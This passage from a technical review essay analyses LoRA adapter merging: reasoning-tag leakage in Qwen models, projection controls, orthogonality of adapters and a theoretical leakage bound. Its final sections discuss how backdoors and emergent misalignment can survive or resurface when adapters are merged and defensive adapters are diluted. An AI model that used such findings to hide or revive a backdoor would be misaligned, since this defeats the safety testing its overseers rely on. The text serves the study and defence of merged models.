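Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning markers in about two-thirds of its answers under the strict ban, far more than after the mild request, perhaps because naming the forbidden tag encouraged the model to write it. A change of wording can therefore bring back a suppressed behavior without any merge. The result also suggests that the reasoning comes from the base model. If Qwen3-14B behaves like Qwen3-8B, leakage would rise when the instruction adapter had less weight, even if the pretraining adapter had no effect on leakage.

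### Dilution or interference

A made-up example shows how dilution alone could produce the effect. Suppose the base model favors reasoning over a direct answer by 3 units, and the instruction adapter at full weight shifts the balance by 5 units the other way. The model then favors a direct answer by 2. At half weight the shift is only 2.5, so the model favors reasoning again by 0.5. The preference flips at t = 0.4, so testing only t = 0 and t = 0.2 would miss it.

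Interference would mean that the pretraining adapter itself pushes the model toward reasoning, or stops the instruction adapter from working. Zou's design can't separate this from dilution, because the two weights always add up to one. A clearer experiment would keep the instruction adapter at full weight and gradually add the pretraining adapter, then separately reduce the instruction adapter's weight with no other adapter attached. Zou reports that performance does not decline steadily as t changes, so dilution may not be the only cause. However, Zou used a single random seed for the merges and gives no numbers for the decline in the text.

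A third possible explanation is that the pretraining adapter learned to write reasoning from its training data, in which case the merge added the behavior instead of reactivating it. Zou acknowledges that the data, MedicalGPT, may contain written reasoning, including the tags and phrases that the leakage measure counts.

### Size, angle and a projection test

Zou compared the two updates matrix by matrix. The pretraining updates were consistently larger. Their cosine similarity, computed with each matrix flattened into a vector, was generally small but rose toward the later layers. Zou reports the values only in graphs.

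The two contributions to the merge are the same size when t = ‖S‖/(‖P‖ + ‖S‖), where ‖·‖ is the overall size of an update. If P were three times as large as S, the contributions would match at t = 0.25, and an equal merge (t = 0.5) would mostly reflect the pretraining adapter.

The small cosine is harder to reconcile with the idea that adapters interfere because their updates overlap. The overlap grows in the later layers, and Zou locates the conflict in the last six to ten. But the evidence for that location comes from comparing the model's activations under a plain prompt and a strict one, not before and after a merge. Two prompts that lead to different first words have to produce different activations near the output, so we should expect the late layers to diverge whatever the cause.

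Zou also tried to repair the merge with a projection. For each layer, Zou treated P − S as the direction of conflict, removed S's component along it, and merged the rest of S with P. As a control, Zou removed a component along a random direction. Zou reports that the projection could improve accuracy, reduce leakage or do both by more than the control, but calls the experiment a toy and gives no figures in the text.

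If the conflict direction is simply the difference between the two matrices, as the description suggests, this test is less informative than it looks. Subtracting a multiple c of P − S from S gives

S − c(P − S) = (1 + c)S − cP,

which is another mixture of the same two updates, with weights that still add up to one. Let P = (2, 0) and S = (0, 1). Removing S's component along P − S = (2, −1) leaves (0.4, 0.8), or 0.2P + 0.8S. Merging this equally with P gives 0.6P + 0.4S, exactly the result of an ordinary merge at t = 0.6. The projection therefore just chooses a different t for each layer. In this example it gives more weight to P, the adapter that supposedly brings the reasoning back, so it would be odd if that reduced leakage.

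The random control doesn't resolve this, because a random direction in a space with millions of dimensions is almost orthogonal to S. Removing S's component along that direction changes S very little unless the experimenter enlarges the change. Ordinary merges at several values of t would be a better control.

Zou's clearest intervention subtracted a multiple of one direction from a model's next-token scores, without merging any adapters. The direction came from the difference between the scores when the model was reasoning and when it was not. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the share of answers that broke the ban fell from over 80% to under 35%. The only figures for a random control come from a different test, which used a direction based on correct and incorrect multiple-choice answers. At the strongest setting, accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose from 35.6% to 54.6% with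 that direction and to 38.6% with a random one. Editing a single direction in the scores can change behavior considerably, but these results do little to explain why the merged adapters leaked.

### What "orthogonal" can mean

A common idea in research on merging is that orthogonal adapters should not interfere, because when two adapters shift an activation at right angles, the sum keeps both shifts in full. Shifts along the same line add or cancel, and the two contributions can no longer be told apart.

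However, adapters can be orthogonal in what they read, in what they write, or only in their products. For two rank-one adapters that read a₁ and a₂ and write b₁ and b₂, the cosine between the products is

cos(a₁, a₂) · cos(b₁, b₂).

It is zero if either factor is zero, and the two cases have different consequences:

| Cosine of the directions read | Cosine of the directions written | Cosine of the products | Response to an input along a₁ |
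|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Only the first adapter responds |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Both respond, at right angles |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | The second responds at a tenth of its maximum |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Both respond along the same line |

Two adapters can therefore respond strongly to the same inputs and still have the small cosines that Zou measured. For a backdoor, separation in what the adapters read is more useful than separation in what they write, because it would keep the backdoor inactive on other adapters' inputs. Separation in what they write only prevents their contributions from adding or cancelling directly at that matrix, and later layers can still combine them.

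Zhang and colleagues kept the outputs of merged adapters separate. They trained one adapter for each of 30 visual concepts and merged all 435 pairs in the image generator SDXL. At each adapted matrix, they randomly assigned every output coordinate to one of the two adapters and doubled the values they kept. The two contributions therefore shared no coordinates and were exactly orthogonal. As a control, they dropped half of each adapter's coordinates independently, so about a quarter of all coordinates still received both contributions.

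Five people chose the image that better represented both concepts, and the majority decided each case. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal merge in 81.3% of cases and to the control in 84.0%, and they preferred the orthogonal merge to the control in 52.7%. Dropping coordinates evidently made the images worse, and making the contributions orthogonal recovered almost none of the loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some interactions between adapters improve the image, so removing them can make it worse.

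This is good evidence that orthogonal outputs are not enough, at least for combining visual concepts. It doesn't test the effect of making the adapters respond to different inputs, because both still responded to every input. And if the outputs were already nearly orthogonal before the intervention, it had little overlap to remove.

Adapters for different tasks often have largely independent directions. Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026) measured this in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* using effective rank, which estimates how many distinct directions a set contains and gives less weight to weak or duplicated ones. When they pooled the adapters' rank-one components, the effective rank of the pool was about 70% of the sum of the separate adapters' effective ranks. The percentage would have been far lower if the adapters had used the same directions.

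Yet a weighted sum of eight image-classification adapters kept, on average, only 63.8% of the accuracy that each adapter had alone. Scene recognition kept 96.6% and traffic-sign recognition 41.8%. Jeong and colleagues attribute much of the loss to unequal sensitivity, meaning that a small change along one direction can affect a task more than a large change along another. When they left the directions as they were and learned a separate weight for each, the average rose to 74.0%. An older method that also learns its merge weights reached 70.0%. The weight given to each direction therefore seems to matter even when the directions overlap little.

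### A bound on leakage

Separation between the parts of the input that adapters read has better theoretical support. In *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, Xu, Min and colleagues (2026) prove that this separation limits leakage between merged adapters, where leakage here means one adapter's effect on inputs from another task. Their model is a single matrix that scores each class, plus one adapter per task, trained with a penalty on large weights.

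The proof assumes that every input is a vector of length one. It also assumes that the dot product of two different inputs from the same task is at most ε₁ in absolute value. For inputs from two different tasks, or from a task and the pretraining data, the limit is ε₂. If both limits are zero, all these pairs are orthogonal.

The penalty gives training no reason to read directions outside its own examples, because these would add to the cost without helping to classify anything. Each row of the trained update BA is therefore a combination of the adapter's N training inputs. An input x from another task can affect the adapter only through its overlap with those inputs. Each overlap is at most ε₂, so a list of all N overlaps has a length of at most √N·ε₂. After a correction for overlap among the training inputs themselves, this gives

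|(BAx)ₖ| ≤ ‖(BA)ₖ‖ · √N · ε₂ / √(1 − δ), where δ = (N − 1)ε₁.

Here (BAx)ₖ is the score that the adapter adds to class k, and ‖(BA)ₖ‖ is the length of the adapter's row for that class. Xu and colleagues write the bound as Cε₂, where C is a constant independent of ε₁ and ε₂. The adapter's effect on another task's input is thus at most proportional to the largest overlap between the two tasks' inputs, and it is zero if the tasks are exactly orthogonal.

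Since x has length one, the added score can never exceed the length of the row, so the bound is informative only if the remaining factor is below 1. With 100 training examples, ε₂ = 0.01 and a negligible δ, the factor is 0.1, so leakage is at most a tenth of that maximum. With 6,000 examples, the size of the insecure-code dataset, ε₂ would have to be below about 0.013 for the bound to be informative.

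Xu and colleagues also derive what merging does to each task's margin, which is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival divided by the overall size of the weights. Let gᵢ be the margin of adapter i's update by itself, nᵢ the size of that update, cᵢ its merge weight and n₀ the size of the pretrained weights. If the tasks are exactly orthogonal, the merged model's margin on task i is

gᵢcᵢnᵢ / √(n₀² + c₁²n₁² + c₂²n₂² + …).

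If two adapters are each the same size as the pretrained weights and are merged at weight 1, each task keeps 1/√3 of gᵢ, or about 58%. The margin stays positive for every positive merge weight, so the merged model still classifies all the training examples correctly. For tasks that overlap slightly, Xu and colleagues prove that the margins stay close to these values and that the error goes to zero as ε₁ and ε₂ do.

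The assumptions are far from the conditions in which people merge adapters for language models. The proof for overlapping tasks requires δ to be at most one half, and possibly much less, so with 6,000 examples ε₁ could be at most about 0.00008. In six image and text benchmarks, Xu and colleagues found average similarities of 0.053 to 0.376 between inputs from the same class and domain. Even at 0.053, the condition would fail beyond about ten examples. The theorem also requires the rank to be at least the number of classes in the task, which is at least two, so it excludes rank-one adapters. It covers only training examples in a linear model.

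Similarity between different domains was much lower, averaging between −0.060 and 0.060. But the bound depends on the largest overlap, and the average can be low even when some pairs overlap a lot. Low average overlap evidently doesn't guarantee a good merge. On Terra Incognita, where each domain is a location, average similarity between locations was at most 0.06, but the merged adapters kept only 64 to 66% of their separate accuracy with all six merging methods tested.

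### What carries over to implanted behaviors

A backdoor doesn't fit the theorem's main assumption, because its inputs are not separate from ordinary ones. A triggered message is usually an ordinary message with a few words added, so the two overlap heavily. The activations at the trigger's tokens may be more distinctive, and a backdoor that responds only to those could still be selective. But training doesn't always produce a backdoor that precise. Lelle's Llama adapters responded to many phrases beginning with "per". Emergent misalignment needs no trigger, so its inputs are even less separate from ordinary ones.

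The theorem's result about merge weights doesn't carry over to language models either. In the exactly orthogonal case, the pretrained weights give every class a score of zero on a new task's inputs, so even a tiny contribution from an adapter can decide the answer. A language model has a normal response to a triggered message, and the backdoor has to outweigh it. Lowering the backdoor's weight can therefore make it fail, as it did in some of Liu and colleagues' merges.

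The same reasoning applies to an adapter that suppresses bad behavior. Suppose one adapter carries a backdoor, a defensive adapter suppresses it, and the mixture passes every test. If someone adds three more adapters and gives all five equal weights that sum to one, the defensive adapter keeps only a fifth of its strength. The backdoor adapter weakens too, but because the network is nonlinear, their effects may not shrink by the same proportion. The new adapters may also counteract one more than the other. Passing the earlier tests is therefore weak evidence that the new mixture is safe.

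Zou's study supports this concern more by illustrating it than by measuring it. The reasoning probably came from the base model, and perhaps also from the pretraining adapter, while the instruction adapter and the prompt suppressed it. An arbitrary backdoor, by contrast, would have to come from an adapter. In both cases, the weights that produce a behavior can remain even when the behavior is absent from the model's answers.

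Anyone who merges adapters should therefore test the final mixture at the weights they plan to use, and test again whenever those weights change. Testing each adapter alone could also reveal a behavior that another adapter was suppressing, if the tests happen to include the behavior's trigger. Randomly deleting parts of a suspicious adapter may be less useful. Zhang and colleagues dropped 90% of an image adapter's output coordinates and scaled up the rest, and the generator still produced recognizable versions of the adapter's concept.
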